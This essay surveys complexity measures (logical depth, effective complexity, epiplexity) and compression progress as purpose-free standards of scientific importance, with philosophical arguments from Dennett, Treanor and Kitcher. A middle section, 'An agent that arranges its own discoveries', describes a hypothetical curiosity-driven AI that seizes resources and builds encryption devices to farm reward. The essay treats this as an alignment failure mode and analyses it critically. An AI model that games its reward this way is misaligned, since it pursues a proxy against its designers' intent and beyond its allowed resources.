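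A string of zeros is shallow because a short loop prints it quickly. A random string is shallow too, since the best available program contains the string and copies it out. The second million digits of π might be deep. They look random, and no known program for printing them is both short and fast. A short but slow program can print them by calculating π and discarding the first million digits. Bennett adds that nobody has proved they are deep. Finding a short program that prints them faster would lower the estimate of their depth.

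Depth also applies to physical objects. A fossil is deep because it is plausible only as the product of a long evolution. The matching surfaces of a broken pane of glass share a large amount of information, but they are shallow because one hammer blow can make them. An old rock can also be shallow if a computer could quickly reproduce its history. Bennett shows that fast processes can't easily turn shallow objects into deep ones, which he calls the slow growth law.

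Two shallow objects can form a deep pair, however. Suppose x is a deep string, r is a random string, and y has a 1 wherever x and r differ and a 0 elsewhere. Both r and y look like coin tosses, and each is shallow on its own, but anyone who has both can quickly recover x. A measure that scores findings one at a time would miss the depth of the pair.

In the slides for *Computation and Civilization*, a talk to supercomputer users, Bennett (2013) asks whether computation theory could supply a "non-anthropocentric criterion of ethical or cultural value". Depth is an attractive candidate, because most books, proofs and organisms plausibly have long histories. But it counts the work that the receiver is spared, even if the receiver had no reason to do it. A table of planetary positions and the second million digits of π both take a lot of work to calculate, but few people have ever needed the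 digits.

Aaronson and colleagues object that running time can also be too low, because simple rules such as those of Conway's Game of Life can produce elaborate patterns very quickly. The tendrils in the coffee don't take long to compute either, so depth doesn't capture what makes the half-mixed cup hard to describe.

### Effective complexity

In 1996, the physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd proposed effective complexity, the length of a description of an object's regularities alone. It closely resembles sophistication, but the model is a probability distribution instead of a set. The total information in the object is the number of bits needed to describe the distribution plus the distribution's entropy. Nihat Ay, Markus Müller and Arleta Szkola worked out the measure's properties in *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth* (2008) and proved that random strings are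 "effectively simple". Strings of zeros and the digits of π are also simple, because their complete descriptions are short.

They also found an unexpected link with logical depth, with a threshold so sharp that they compare it to a phase transition. Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues give a closely related result in *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (2013). Up to small corrections, a string's logical depth is the busy beaver function of its sophistication, so the time needed to produce a string from its shortest description grows extremely fast as its sophistication increases. No laboratory or library could contain an object that took that long to compute from its shortest program. These measures separate structure from noise correctly, but for an observer with unlimited time, to whom almost everything in the world may be simple.

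### Epiplexity

An observer with unlimited time also gains no information from mathematical proofs, including Euclid's, because every theorem follows from the axioms. Finzi and colleagues list this among the cases that classical theory can't account for. Another is AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess at a superhuman level from the rules alone. The rules and training method can be written in little space, but the trained network takes megabytes.

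Their remedy is to give the observer a time limit T. A program P counts as a model of a data source X only if, within T steps, it can both produce samples and state the probability of any given item. Among these programs, let P* be the one with the shortest expected two-part description:

P* = the program that minimises |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

Epiplexity is the length of this program, S(X) = |P*|. The other part, H(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)], is the time-bounded entropy, the number of bits that even the best model within the time bound cannot predict. Minimum description length is a way to choose a model for given data, whereas Finzi and colleagues want to use epiplexity to choose the data.

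Limiting the observer's running time greatly changes the measured entropy of pseudorandom data. Suppose a generator stretches a 256-bit seed into a million bits. The output has a Shannon entropy of 256 bits and a Kolmogorov complexity not much higher. For an observer who cannot break the generator, the output has a time-bounded entropy of nearly a million bits and an epiplexity close to a small constant. Finzi and colleagues prove this for all observers whose running time grows only as a power of the length of the data, assuming that the generator is secure against such observers.

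Simply adding a time limit to sophistication doesn't work, because every string would score almost zero. The model could be a general-purpose interpreter with a timer, which is a short program, and everything specific to the string could go into the data part.

Stretches of π's digits taken from random places have low epiplexity, for a reason that depends on the observer's computing time. An observer with enough time to calculate the digits needs only a short program to do so. To an observer without enough time, the digits look random, as far as anyone knows, and the program that treats them as coin tosses is also short.

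| Measure | What it counts | Million zeros | Million coin tosses | Million digits of π |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov complexity | Bits in the shortest program | Very low | About a million | Very low |
| Sophistication and effective complexity | Bits that describe regularities | Very low | Very low | Very low |
| Logical depth | Steps taken by short programs | Low | Low | Possibly high |
| Epiplexity | Bits in the best affordable model | Very low | Very low | Very low |

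The theory gives only a weak guarantee that data with high epiplexity exist. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse), some data sources have epiplexity that grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of their length. For a million bits, that logarithm is only about 20, so the case that ordinary data contain large amounts of learnable structure rests on measurement.

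### Reading structure off a learning curve

Nobody can search all programs, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks as the models. A network that predicts text produces a probability for each next token (a character or piece of a word), and its loss is the surprisal of the token that actually comes. As it trains, the loss falls and then levels off. Their simpler estimate of epiplexity is the area between the curve and its final level:

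epiplexity ≈ Σ (loss on token i during training − loss of the final network on token i)

If the loss falls in a straight line from 5 bits per token to 3 over a million tokens, the estimate is a million bits. The area is small for random data, because the loss never falls, and for a simple pattern, because the loss drops at once and stays there. It is large only when the loss falls substantially over many tokens.

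This estimate is the difference between two code lengths, each of which could be too long, so it isn't a strict upper bound. The more rigorous method trains a "student" network on synthetic tokens from a "teacher" and counts the bits needed to specify those tokens to someone who already has the student. That number is roughly the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two networks' predictions, summed over the training run. This method is two to ten times slower. The simple estimate is usually several times larger, but the two methods rank datasets similarly, especially when the datasets are related. For either method, Finzi and colleagues try many network sizes and amounts of training and keep the combination with the shortest total description for each computing budget.

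They tested the idea by training networks to predict cellular automata from the same family as Rule 110. The networks saw a row of 64 cells and had to predict its state 48 steps later. Rule 15 produces repeating patterns, which the networks learned almost immediately, so time-bounded entropy and epiplexity were both low. The networks never learned to predict Rule 30, which had maximal time-bounded entropy and no epiplexity. Under Rule 54, small structures move along the row and collide. The networks' loss kept falling slowly, and epiplexity was high. The three rules are about equally short and take the same amount of computation to run.

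More computing power can also reduce the amount of structure measured. In a version with 64 steps of Rule 54, some networks predicted the final state directly while others wrote out intermediate states. As the computing budget grew, the direct predictors learned more about the moving structures, and epiplexity rose. Past a certain budget, the networks that wrote out intermediate states gave the shorter total description, and epiplexity fell abruptly. These networks had probably learned to apply the rule itself.

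Finding the rule behind a mass of confusing behaviour is close to what people mean by a scientific breakthrough, yet it lowers the epiplexity of the data. This makes epiplexity an awkward measure of discovery. The same finding would count as compression progress, since it shortens the total description. In an example from *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), a risk model can learn a lot from a simulator of market crises, but if it also receives the simulator's code, the epiplexity of the simulated prices can collapse. Finzi and colleagues consider such collapses uncommon for natural data, where brute-force simulation from the laws of physics is infeasible and more computing power should usually reveal more structure.

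### Text, chess and pictures

The comparison of natural data covered 5 billion tokens each of web text, online chess games and small greyscale images. It used networks of up to 160 million parameters and a budget of 6 × 10^18 arithmetic operations. Text had the most structure, as measured by epiplexity, followed by chess and then images, although the images contained the most information in total. More than 99% of the information in the images was random, mainly the exact brightness of each pixel. Even in text, structure was a tiny fraction of the total information.

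They then extended the comparison to a trillion tokens and 10^25 operations, about the training budget of a language model with 70 billion parameters. No new training was necessary, because other researchers had already published formulas for how loss falls with network size and data. Text was again at the top and images at the bottom. When computing power is no longer the constraint, the estimate becomes

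S(X) = β/(1 − β) × D₀^β × D^(1−β)

where D is the number of tokens in the dataset and D₀ and β describe how loss falls with more training data. With β at about 0.28, a typical value for text, doubling the dataset raises its epiplexity by a factor of about 1.65. A smaller β means slower improvement and, for large datasets, a higher score. So the formula treats slow learning as a sign that there is a lot to learn. An inefficient learner would also be slow, which is why the estimates depend on how well the experimenters tune their networks.

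### Does more structure transfer?

Finzi and colleagues argue that epiplexity matters mainly because structure that a network learns from one dataset may be useful on a task it has never seen. Their cleanest test uses the same chess games in two formats. One lists the moves and then the final position, which follows mechanically from the moves. The other gives the final position first, so the network has to predict the moves that led to it. Classical theory assigns both formats the same information. At larger computing budgets, the position-first format had higher epiplexity and higher time-bounded entropy.

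Networks of 10 million parameters trained on each format were given 50,000 examples of two new tasks. The two networks did equally well on chess puzzles with a difficulty rating above 2,000. The network trained on the position-first format was significantly more accurate on the other task, which was to sort positions into nine classes by which side was ahead and by how much. It had probably learned to represent positions better because it had to work backwards from them.

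The other comparison involves Adaptive Data Optimization, a method that shifts a language model's training towards the kinds of text on which the loss is falling fastest. Models of 1.3 billion parameters were trained this way on 125 billion tokens and tested on seven tasks and two unfamiliar collections of text. Their task performance was better than with ordinary sampling. Finzi and colleagues calculated that the method had also selected data with higher epiplexity, although it was not designed to do so.

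Both results agree, but each compares only two ways of arranging or choosing data, and one of the two chess tasks showed no difference. The ranking of text above images also fits the fact that training on text carries over to unusually many tasks, but this adds little evidence because text and images differ in so many other ways. The evidence makes epiplexity a plausible guide to training data but doesn't show how strong the relationship is.

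Finzi and colleagues describe epiplexity as "agnostic to whether these structures are relevant to a specific downstream task". A network can learn a great deal of structure from a dataset without any of it helping on the task at hand. This agnosticism makes the measure purpose-free, but it also means that only experiments like the ones above can show whether epiplexity is linked to usefulness.

### The choice of language

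All these scores depend on the language in which the observer writes descriptions. Switching languages changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most the length of a program that translates one language into the other. That length is negligible for terabytes of data, but a translator of several thousand bits could reverse any ranking of findings worth 500 bits. Someone could even design a language in which a one-bit program prints a chosen string, however random it looks.

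The counting bound holds in every language, so no language that the observer chooses in advance makes noise score well in general. But the language can determine which patterns score well, and for small findings it may matter more than the data. The choice of language therefore affects the ranking of real patterns much more than it affects resistance to noise.

Logical depth is more sensitive than Kolmogorov complexity to the choice of machine. *Approximations of Algorithmic and Structural Complexity Validate Cognitive-behavioural Experimental Results* (2015) says that changing machines changes logical depth by a multiplicative factor, but Kolmogorov complexity by only an additive constant. Bennett allows for larger differences, since one machine may need t² + 4t + 23 steps for what another does in t. A computation that takes a million steps on one machine could then take about a trillion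 on the other.

In measurements of epiplexity, the kind of network and the format of the data play the role of the language. In the smaller comparison, the networks received each image as a single sequence of pixels, row by row. In the larger one, replacing raw pixels with codes for patches considerably raised the epiplexity of images. Some of the gap between text and images may therefore exist because people have already divided text into meaningful units.

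### Who decides what counts as noise

In 2003 the philosopher James McAllister raised a more basic objection to effective complexity. A set of measurements contains many patterns, each with its own remainder, and he argued that investigators decide which part to treat as noise according to their interests. If he is right, effective complexity is not purpose-free. In an hourly record of air temperature, for example, a climatologist may treat the difference between day and night as noise, while someone who heats a greenhouse cares mainly about that difference. For a string of digits with no physical meaning, McAllister thought that effective complexity would be close to zero, equal to the whole Kolmogorov complexity, or arbitrary, depending on the rule for identifying the regular part.

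In another article that year, he went further and argued that no one can compress empirical data at all, because irregular disturbances affect every reading. Charles Twardy, Steve Gardner and David Dowe argued in a 2005 reply that real datasets do compress, and gave theoretical reasons and examples. They used minimum message length, a close relative of minimum description length, in which the theory that gives the shortest total message also has the highest posterior probability.

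They are clearly right about compressibility. A model can still make partly random data much shorter. The 1,000 records with 900 yeses shrink to about 474 bits even if the 100 exceptions follow no pattern.

Their approach also answers much of the objection about noise, although they were replying to a different article. Suppose that stating the daily temperature cycle takes 200 bits and saves half a bit per hourly reading. The savings equal those 200 bits after 400 hours, or about 17 days. The yearly cycle takes longer to save as many bits as it uses, but it eventually does. An observer who wants the shortest total description therefore keeps both cycles. Noise is whatever no pattern within the observer's computing power can shorten, counting the bits needed to state the pattern. The climatologist and the greenhouse owner get the same answer if they start from the same record, language and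 computing power.

They may not start from the same record, though. A climatologist could store only monthly averages, which would erase the daily cycle before any calculation. Aaronson and colleagues faced this problem when they gave up on sophistication in their experiments and instead measured the compressed size of a blurred picture of the coffee cup. They ask who decides which details are "incidental", and whether the result would then describe the coffee or only human eyesight. They answer that physics suggests natural choices. Particles interact with their neighbours, and instruments pick up large features more easily than small ones, so averaging over small regions of space makes sense. In the simulation with interacting particles, the blurred cup's complexity rose and then fell, as they had hoped.

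This answer works well for coffee, where there is a physical reason to prefer one way of blurring. It is weaker for hospital records or a survey, where somebody chose the questions for a reason. A purpose-free measure can separate structure from noise in such data, but the purposes of the people who collected the data have already determined which structure they contain.

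## Thought experiments in which worthless results score high

Random data almost never compress much, so a large saving in bits is good evidence that a pattern is real. In 2009 Steve Rayhawk thought of a case in which the pattern is real and the saving is arbitrarily large, but hardly anyone would care. In 2010 Looks published it.

### The random seed

A high-quality pseudorandom generator turns a seed of n random bits into a sequence of 2n bits. An agent receives the sequence but not the seed. It cannot tell the sequence from coin tosses, so it stores all 2n bits. Once it looks up the seed, it can discard the sequence and keep only the seed and the generator's code, whose length does not depend on n. The description shrinks from about 2n bits to about n, which is n bits of compression progress by Schmidhuber's definition.

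If the seed is a million bits long, the agent saves about a million bits. That is roughly 1,900 times the 526 bits it could save on a trial in which 900 of 1,000 patients recovered, and it would save even more with a longer seed. Looks writes that most people would find this kind of progress very uninteresting.

The score here reflects a real pattern rather than noise, because the sequence had a short description all along and the agent learned it. But the score doesn't measure importance, and it probably doesn't measure human surprise either, since no one is surprised that a seed reproduces its own sequence.

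### Charging for running time

The gain depends on whether the agent counts running time as well as program length when it measures a description. If only length counts, the agent never needed the seed. It could store roughly the first n bits of the sequence, along with a program that tries every possible seed until one produces those bits and then prints the rest. (With n + 10 stored bits, the chance that a wrong seed also fits is below one in a thousand.) This description is also about n bits long, so looking up the seed saves nothing and Rayhawk's objection no longer applies.

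But trying 2ⁿ seeds takes extremely long. Schmidhuber suggests a cost that takes this into account:

cost = program length + log₂(running time)

Halving the running time then lowers the total by one bit. A string's Levin complexity, which is closely related to the speed prior, is the lowest such total for any program that outputs it. Looks calculates that the agent's total is about n + log n bits without the seed and about n bits with it, so the seed saves at most about log n bits. For a million-bit seed, that would be only about 20 bits.

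This calculation seems wrong. The search takes about n × 2ⁿ steps, and the logarithm of that is n + log₂ n. The program must also contain the first n bits of the sequence, because anything much shorter could not single out one seed among 2ⁿ. The total is about 2n, no better than storing the whole sequence. With the seed, the total is about n, so the seed still saves about n bits.

| How the agent counts | Cost without the seed | Cost with the seed | Saving |
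|---|---|---|---|
| Length only, unlimited time | n | n | 0 |
| Length plus log of time, according to Looks | n + log n | n | log n |
| Length plus log of time, with the stored bits included | 2n | n | n |
| Length only, too little time to search | 2n | n | n |

Adding a term for running time to a program's length does help when a short seed produces a long sequence. Suppose a 256-bit seed produces a million bits. An agent that has to store them all saves nearly a million bits when it learns the seed. If the agent may instead start from a program that searches for the seed, its starting total is only about 520 bits, with 256 for the stored bits and slightly more than 256 for the running time. Learning the seed reduces this to about 280, so the gain is roughly the length of the seed.

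However, no agent could run that search, because a machine testing a billion billion seeds per second would need about 10^51 years. In Schmidhuber's framework the agent has to run a compressor on its history to measure the compressor's performance, so a program that never finishes in practice cannot serve as a starting point. Looks points out that the theory is meant for agents with such computational limits, and for them the full gain returns.

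### An agent that arranges its own discoveries

In Rayhawk's case, the sequence and the seed appear without anyone seeking them. Anyone who uses compression progress to rank existing results could ignore the problem, since few datasets come with a secret key that makes them compressible. The problem is harder to ignore when an agent chooses its actions to get the highest score. Schmidhuber's paper formally defines such an agent as one that takes the action with the largest expected sum of curiosity rewards over the rest of its life.

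Schmidhuber presented the idea at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, where the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected from the audience. Yudkowsky retold the exchange in a 2016 talk, published as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *AI Alignment*. In Yudkowsky's account, Schmidhuber proposed better compression of environmental data as the one goal an AI needs, because science and art both serve it. Yudkowsky agreed that science does, but said that a device that encrypts streams of ones and zeros and then reveals the key would serve it far better.

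*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) describes the strategy more fully. The agent appropriates resources and builds devices that generate secret keys. Each device shows the agent a long series of observations that seem complex but are very regular data in encrypted form, and then reveals the key. The encrypted data contain the kind of regularities Schmidhuber had asked for, previously unknown but quickly learnable.

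An agent can't save more bits than it has stored, so over time its compression progress can't outpace the data it takes in. Schmidhuber allowed 100,000 bits per second for a human lifetime of input. At that rate, a device that encrypts an endless row of ones and reveals a new key every minute would give the agent almost 6 million bits of progress per minute, or about 8.6 billion per day. No scientific theory could do as well, because observations of nature are usually partly predictable before the discovery and partly noisy after it. The encrypted stream goes from completely unpredictable to completely predictable, which is close to the maximum progress possible under the definition.

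Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* explains the mistake by comparing the options Schmidhuber considered with the larger set available to the AI. Among the options he considered, doing art and science scored highest on his formula and was also what he valued. The larger set includes the encryption device, which scores much higher on the formula and much lower on his values. Soares compares this to linear programming, where the best solution lies at a corner of the permitted region. If a formula leaves out something people care about, nothing stops an optimiser from pushing it to an extreme. Compression progress leaves out whether a regularity holds anywhere outside the device.

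A weak agent that can't build devices would have to explore its surroundings, and might look curious in the way Schmidhuber intended. Yudkowsky warns that good behaviour at this stage doesn't guarantee good behaviour once the agent is more capable and has more options. The device also breaks the link Schmidhuber assumed between explaining the past and predicting the future. The key helps the agent explain much of its past, but not predict anything beyond the stream the key unlocks.

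Redefining interest as expected future progress does not solve the problem. An observer who knows nothing about the encrypted stream would expect no progress, because the data have yielded none for a long time. But Herrmann and Schmidhuber allow for priors based on content, so an agent that built the device, and knows to the minute when the next breakthrough will come, would expect progress.

A better defence comes from Schmidhuber's original formula, which compares the old and new compressors on the same history. Once the device has revealed a key, the key is part of that history. Suppose the compressor has learned to search the whole history for keys before encoding anything. It can then compress the next encrypted stream as soon as the key arrives, without improving. The old and new compressors do equally well, so progress is zero from the second key onwards.

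This works only for some compressors. Schmidhuber's first curious machine, from 1990, used a neural network that predicted each observation from earlier ones. Here the key comes after the stream, so a compressor of that type has to learn each new key, and the agent is rewarded every time. The agent could also replace the keys with small puzzles, each different enough that any compressor has to learn it afresh. The red boxes of easy patterns in Schmidhuber's example come close to this.

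### Counting only structure

If the problem is that the agent is rewarded for random-looking bits, a natural fix is to reward it only for structural information, which epiplexity measures. In the seed case, the theorem of Finzi and colleagues on secure generators implies that Rayhawk's sequence has about 2n random bits and that its epiplexity stays close to a small constant, however large n is.

When the agent also has the seed, a short program can model the seed and the sequence together by drawing n random bits and running the generator on them. The random content of the pair is n bits, and the structure is still just the generator's code, so nearly all of the saving comes from a reduction in random content. An agent rewarded for structure would get a small reward when it first learned how the generator works and almost none for any later seed. The same is true of the encryption device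 if it keeps using one cipher.

This result relies on treating the seed as data. Finzi and colleagues define epiplexity for a source that can produce many sequences, not for a single sequence. If someone applied the definition to one known sequence, the best program could be the generator with the seed written into it, and the n bits of the seed would count as structure.

Even if the score were calculated correctly, an optimising agent would look for the next best way to raise it. Yudkowsky expects this whenever designers patch a goal by forbidding one bad strategy, because a more capable system finds a similar strategy that the patch does not cover. Soares makes the same criticism. An agent rewarded for finding structure could run simulations that take little computation to produce but a long time to learn, such as the cellular automaton Rule 54. The agent would then be studying real structure,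 but it might not learn anything that people want to know.

### Weighting data by importance

Looks proposes a different remedy, which he calls weighted compression progress. The designer decides in advance how much each kind of data matters. Progress on a pseudorandom sequence gets a weight of zero, while progress on knowledge found in books or on images of human faces gets a positive weight. Looks gives no formula, but the obvious one is

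weighted progress = Σ weight of data i × bits saved on data i

This removes Rayhawk's case. It can also separate the 900 recovered patients from the 900 pale grains of sand, though both save 526 bits. If the patients' records have a weight of 1 and the sand 0.01, the scores are 526 and about 5, a difference that comes entirely from the weights.

Looks says that the weights are most obvious in people's interest in faces and in relations with one another. In his view, even music and mathematics are worth compressing only because they are grounded in embodied experience. A score with such weights is no longer purpose-free, though it may still be a good one. Looks calls it less elegant but perhaps more practical. But Kumar and Garrabrant saw modelling what people want as a source of danger, and a designer who adopted compression progress to avoid such modelling would have to put that information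 back in.

The weights also leave gaps. An agent could encrypt pictures of faces instead of rows of ones, and someone would have to decide whether the encrypted pictures still count as images of faces. A more ordinary problem is that the weights apply to data, but importance often belongs to a particular result. In a hospital's records, an analyst might discover that a drug works, or that a clerk gave odd numbers to everyone admitted in the morning. Both discoveries shorten the same file, so to rank them correctly the designer would have to weight the findings themselves, which requires already knowing which ones matter.

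### Chmess

The seed and the encryption device both rely on data that look random until a secret is revealed, but some worthless subjects involve no such trick. In *Higher Order Truths about Chmess*, Dennett (2007) invents a game that is exactly like chess except that the king can move two squares in any direction. Chmess has as many truths as chess, infinitely many, and they are just as hard to discover. For example, there is a definite answer to whether a king and rook can still force checkmate against a king that moves twice as far, and working it out might take skill. Dennett didn't check whether anyone had ever played the game, because he thought the answer wasn't worth his time.

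If people did study chmess, they would make mistakes, and others would publish corrections. Someone would show that Jones's proof overlooks a possibility, and someone else would show that this criticism depends on a doubtful lemma. Dennett calls these the higher-order truths of chmess, and he quotes the psychologist Donald Hebb's dictum that "if it isn't worth doing, it isn't worth doing well."

Dennett wanted to warn graduate students against building careers on "artifactual puzzles of no abiding significance", as he calls them in *Higher-order truths about chmess* (2006), the journal version of the essay. He sees the same trap in laboratory science, where researchers who have mastered a technique and bought the equipment may go on filling in tables of data that nobody cares about any more. Dennett was not writing about measures of interest, but every new entry in such a table can still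 reduce uncertainty.

Chmess is a hard case for purpose-free measures because it has real structure. An observer who learned which positions are winning would gain information. A good theory of the game would greatly shorten a table of positions and their outcomes, and that table would probably be logically deep too, since computing it from the rules takes a lot of work. Epiplexity should also be high, since chmess, like the chess that AlphaZero mastered, has a few simple rules from which a learner can extract a great deal. The problem is clear even without measurements, because a filter that removes noise but keeps chess will also keep chmess.

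There are also many such games. If each of the six kinds of chess piece had ten possible ways of moving, there would be a million combinations. Many would be dull or broken, but keeping even one in a hundred would leave 10,000 games to master. Herrmann and Schmidhuber mention the Mandelbrot set, a fractal generated by a very short formula, as an artificial object that may keep yielding new layers of regularities. Such a supply of things to learn suits a machine that is supposed to go on learning forever, but it also means the machine could stay busy indefinitely without producing any results that matter.

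A defender of compression progress could reply that chess and chmess score differently in practice, because Schmidhuber's observer compresses its own history. An observer that has read the world's newspapers and libraries has stored many chess games and no chmess games, so a truth about chess shortens its record and a truth about chmess doesn't. This is correct for an observer with a fixed record of that kind, but chess is in the record because people care about it, so the choice of data reflects human interests. An agent that can act could also play a billion games of chmess against itself and add them to its history.

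### The sole standard or one of several

One could also deny that chmess is worthless. Learning it might build skills that transfer to other problems, and mathematicians studied prime numbers for centuries before cryptographers found a use for them. Dennett tests whether a question is worthwhile by asking whether anybody outside the field can be made to care about the answer, and whether bright undergraduates see the point. He considers failure a warning sign rather than proof that the question is worthless, because some very abstruse topics deserve study and people often ridicule the best bold ideas at first. Still, it is hard to believe that all 10,000 games are worth mastering, and the measures give no reason to prefer the few that might be.

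The cases refute the claim that a high score is enough to make a result important. One convincing counterexample is enough to do this, and chmess is the most convincing because no technical repair removes it. The cases do not show that important results score low. They also leave open whether, among the results scientists actually produce, high-scoring ones tend to be more important than low-scoring ones. That depends on how common cases like chmess are, which we cannot learn from a thought experiment. Such cases are probably much rarer in a journal, where people have chosen the questions, than in the output of a machine that invents its own.

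Schmidhuber's 2008 paper allows for standards other than compression progress. He writes that the real goal of many cognitive systems is to solve problems given from outside, and his formal agent can also earn external rewards. However, simply adding the two kinds of reward gives little protection against the encryption device. If the agent loses 1,000 points for bumping into a wall and earns one point for each bit of progress, a day with the device offsets 8.6 million collisions. Limiting the internal reward would prevent this, as would using the score only to rank results that have already passed a separate test of whether anyone has a use for them.

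## Arguments over whether importance needs someone's questions or decisions

Philosophers have a standard argument that inquiry aims at something besides truth. Treanor (2012), in *Trivial Truths and the Aim of Inquiry*, illustrates it with two true statements behind two doors. One gives the distance in millimetres between two particular grains of sand. The other says that stars form when massive clouds of molecular hydrogen collapse under gravity. Anyone who wants to learn about the world would rather open the second door. Since both statements are true, the preference must come from something else, such as the importance of the statement about stars. Some philosophers, including William Alston, have described this additional aim as a matter of what is important to us. If they are right, a purpose-free measure leaves out the importance it is supposed to find.

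Treanor thinks the argument is bad. Suppose the doors hide "Affan has a daughter" and "Affan has a daughter and a son". An inquirer would again prefer the second door, but only because there is more truth behind it. The word "and" makes the extra truth easy to see. The statement about stars has no "and", but it also contains several truths: that stars form, that they form from clouds, that the clouds consist of molecular hydrogen, and so on. Treanor compares counting sentences to measuring whisky by passing the bottle round and counting swigs. The argument requires two truths of equal size, one of them better to know than the other, and nobody who uses it has shown that the sand and the stars are such a pair.

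This is the best philosophical case for a purpose-free measure, although Treanor doesn't propose one. If the statement about stars contains more truth, an inquirer with no purposes would still have a reason to prefer it, and a formula might measure how much more truth it contains.

### Measuring the amount of truth

Treanor's follow-up paper, *Truth and Epistemic Value*, shows how hard it is to find that formula. It compares the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* with a tourist pamphlet about a ruined Scottish castle. The encyclopedia obviously contains more truth, but counting sentences can't measure this, because someone could rewrite the encyclopedia as one enormous sentence. Bertrand Russell and other early twentieth-century philosophers hoped to break every statement down into atomic truths, which one could then count. Treanor doubts that such atoms exist. Even if they did, the pamphlet describes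 the castle as made of sandstone without describing everything that sandstone is, so translating it into atoms would add to its content.

Counting also fails for infinite collections. The pamphlet covers less than the encyclopedia, so the collection of truths it leaves out contains more truth. But both collections of omitted truths are infinite, and presumably the same size of infinity, so a count cannot tell them apart. Treanor also rejects the idea of measuring truth by what it enables people to do. People can do more because they know more, and abilities are as hard to count as truths.

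Information theory answers part of this. Suppose an observer knows that Affan has two children and thinks each is equally likely to be a girl or a boy. "Affan has a daughter" then has a probability of 3/4 and a surprisal of 0.42 bits, while "Affan has a daughter and a son" has a probability of 1/2 and a surprisal of 1 bit. Rewording a statement doesn't change its surprisal, because its probability stays the same. A statement also has at least as much surprisal as any statement it implies. But surprisal depends on what the observer believed beforehand, whereas Treanor was looking for a quantity that belongs to the truth itself.

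### A long list of grains

The sand statement ranks below the star statement partly because it is so short. Suppose someone numbers a million grains scattered over a square kilometre of beach and records where each one lies to the nearest millimetre. Each grain has a trillion possible positions, so recording one position takes about 40 bits and the whole list takes about 40 million. A thousand-page textbook on stars has roughly three million characters, or 24 million bits at the usual eight bits per character. If more bits mean more truth, the inquirer should choose the list over the textbook.

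A defender could say that the textbook contains more information than its length suggests, because a theory of stars changes beliefs about every star. If the theory gave only a thousandth of a bit about each of a hundred billion stars in the galaxy, it would give 100 million bits in total. But a list of two and a half million grains of sand would provide as much information, and the list could be made longer because the beach has many more grains.

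One could also argue that the list is better to know, and that people turn it down only because collecting and memorising it would be tedious. Pritchard (2019), in *Intellectual virtues and the epistemic value of truth*, considers a similar defence of counting grains on a beach and finds it hard to believe, since no sensible person would want the number even "on a plate". Pritchard agrees that weighty truths seem to contain more truth, "whatever that is supposed to mean", but notes that a long conjunction of pointless claims is still insignificant. In his view, a person who loves truth wants beliefs that fit the world in fundamental ways, and importance is whatever such a person would seek. This plausibly describes good inquirers, but it doesn't define importance in a way that a program could calculate.

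Measures of structure handle the list better than information gain does. If the grains lie at random, no model shortens the record of their positions, so the list yields no compression progress. A theory of how stars form can shorten a large body of observations, so compression progress ranks the textbook above the list, as nearly everyone would. But this is no longer Treanor's explanation of the preference, because the list contains a great deal of truth, and an inquirer who rejects it must want pattern as well as truth. Pattern is not enough for importance either, because a complete theory of Dennett's chmess would have plenty of it.

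### Explaining much by little

The idea that pattern is what inquirers value is older than compression progress. In 1974 the philosopher Michael Friedman proposed that science gives understanding by reducing the number of independent facts that people have to accept without explanation. His main example was the kinetic theory of gases. People once had to accept Boyle's law about pressure and volume and Graham's law about how fast gases diffuse as separate facts. Both follow from the assumption that gases consist of molecules that obey Newton's laws.

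Friedman's proposal requires counting independent facts, so it meets the same difficulty as counting truths. Someone could join Boyle's law and Kepler's laws of planetary motion with an "and", then claim to have reduced several laws to one. Friedman blocked this with a rule that a statement counts as several facts if it divides into parts that people could have separate grounds for accepting. In 1976 Philip Kitcher objected that the rule also excludes good explanations. To explain how an insulated gas behaves as it expands, a physicist combines the gas law with the conservation of energy, and people can have separate grounds for accepting each.

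Kitcher's own version, from 1981, counts patterns of argument instead of facts. A science unifies its subject when it derives many conclusions by reusing a few patterns. He saw that this allows spurious unification, because a single pattern can derive any fact P: God wants P to be true, whatever God wants is true, therefore P. He therefore required patterns to be stringent, meaning that they restrict what one can derive with them. The pattern about God fails this requirement because it would work equally well for the opposite of P.

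Two-part descriptions rule out empty unifications without a special rule. Saying that God willed 1,000 coin tosses only makes the record of them longer, because every toss must still be written down. Joining Boyle's law to Kepler's laws doesn't shorten the description either, because the combined statement is as long as its parts. In this respect, compression progress is a more exact version of the unification proposal.

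Compression accounts less well for explanation. If the sun's height is known, one can calculate the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, or the pole's height from the shadow's length. Either calculation shortens a record of poles and shadows by about the same amount. But the pole explains the shadow and not the other way around, and a formula that counts only bits doesn't capture this difference. Unification also can't settle which facts are worth unifying.

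### Kitcher's change of mind

Kitcher himself came to reject any single standard of scientific significance, which Longino (2022), in *Science and the Common Good*, identifies as the main departure from his earlier views. In *Organizing Inquiry*, a chapter of his 2001 book *Science, Truth, and Democracy*, Kitcher complains that philosophers "conjure up general measures of content, or explanatory power, or information" and then ask how much risk of error a given amount is worth. He thinks this question has no general answer because significance depends on context. Any measure would reflect what people find significant when they design it, and their view of that may be quite different by the time the research is finished.

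*Regarding scientific significance* (Magnus 2008), an unpublished paper on Kitcher's book, develops the case against measures that ignore interests. It considers the suggestion that a truth is significant if it helps people discover further truths. A truth that helps someone catalogue trivia would then be significant. Requiring the further truths to be significant too would make the definition circular or endless. Magnus does allow one comparison that needs no interests. If one body of knowledge includes everything in another and more, it is better to have the larger one. But few scientific theories are related this way, and the rule doesn't measure how much the extra knowledge is worth.

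Kitcher instead proposes a significance graph, a diagram whose arrows show how one question gets its significance from another. Magnus illustrates it with syphilis. Before researchers found the bacterium responsible, they studied how cases varied with climate and season, hoping for a clue to the cause. The question about climate got its significance from the question about the cause, which mattered because people wanted to treat the disease. Once researchers found the bacterium, the question about climate lost its significance.

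Information gain can reproduce much of this account. If θ is the cause of syphilis, data on climate have a high expected information gain while the cause is unknown and almost none once it is known. The formula captures this change without any input from the community, but it does not determine that θ should be the cause of syphilis. If θ were the seasonal pattern itself, the data would have remained just as informative after the discovery.

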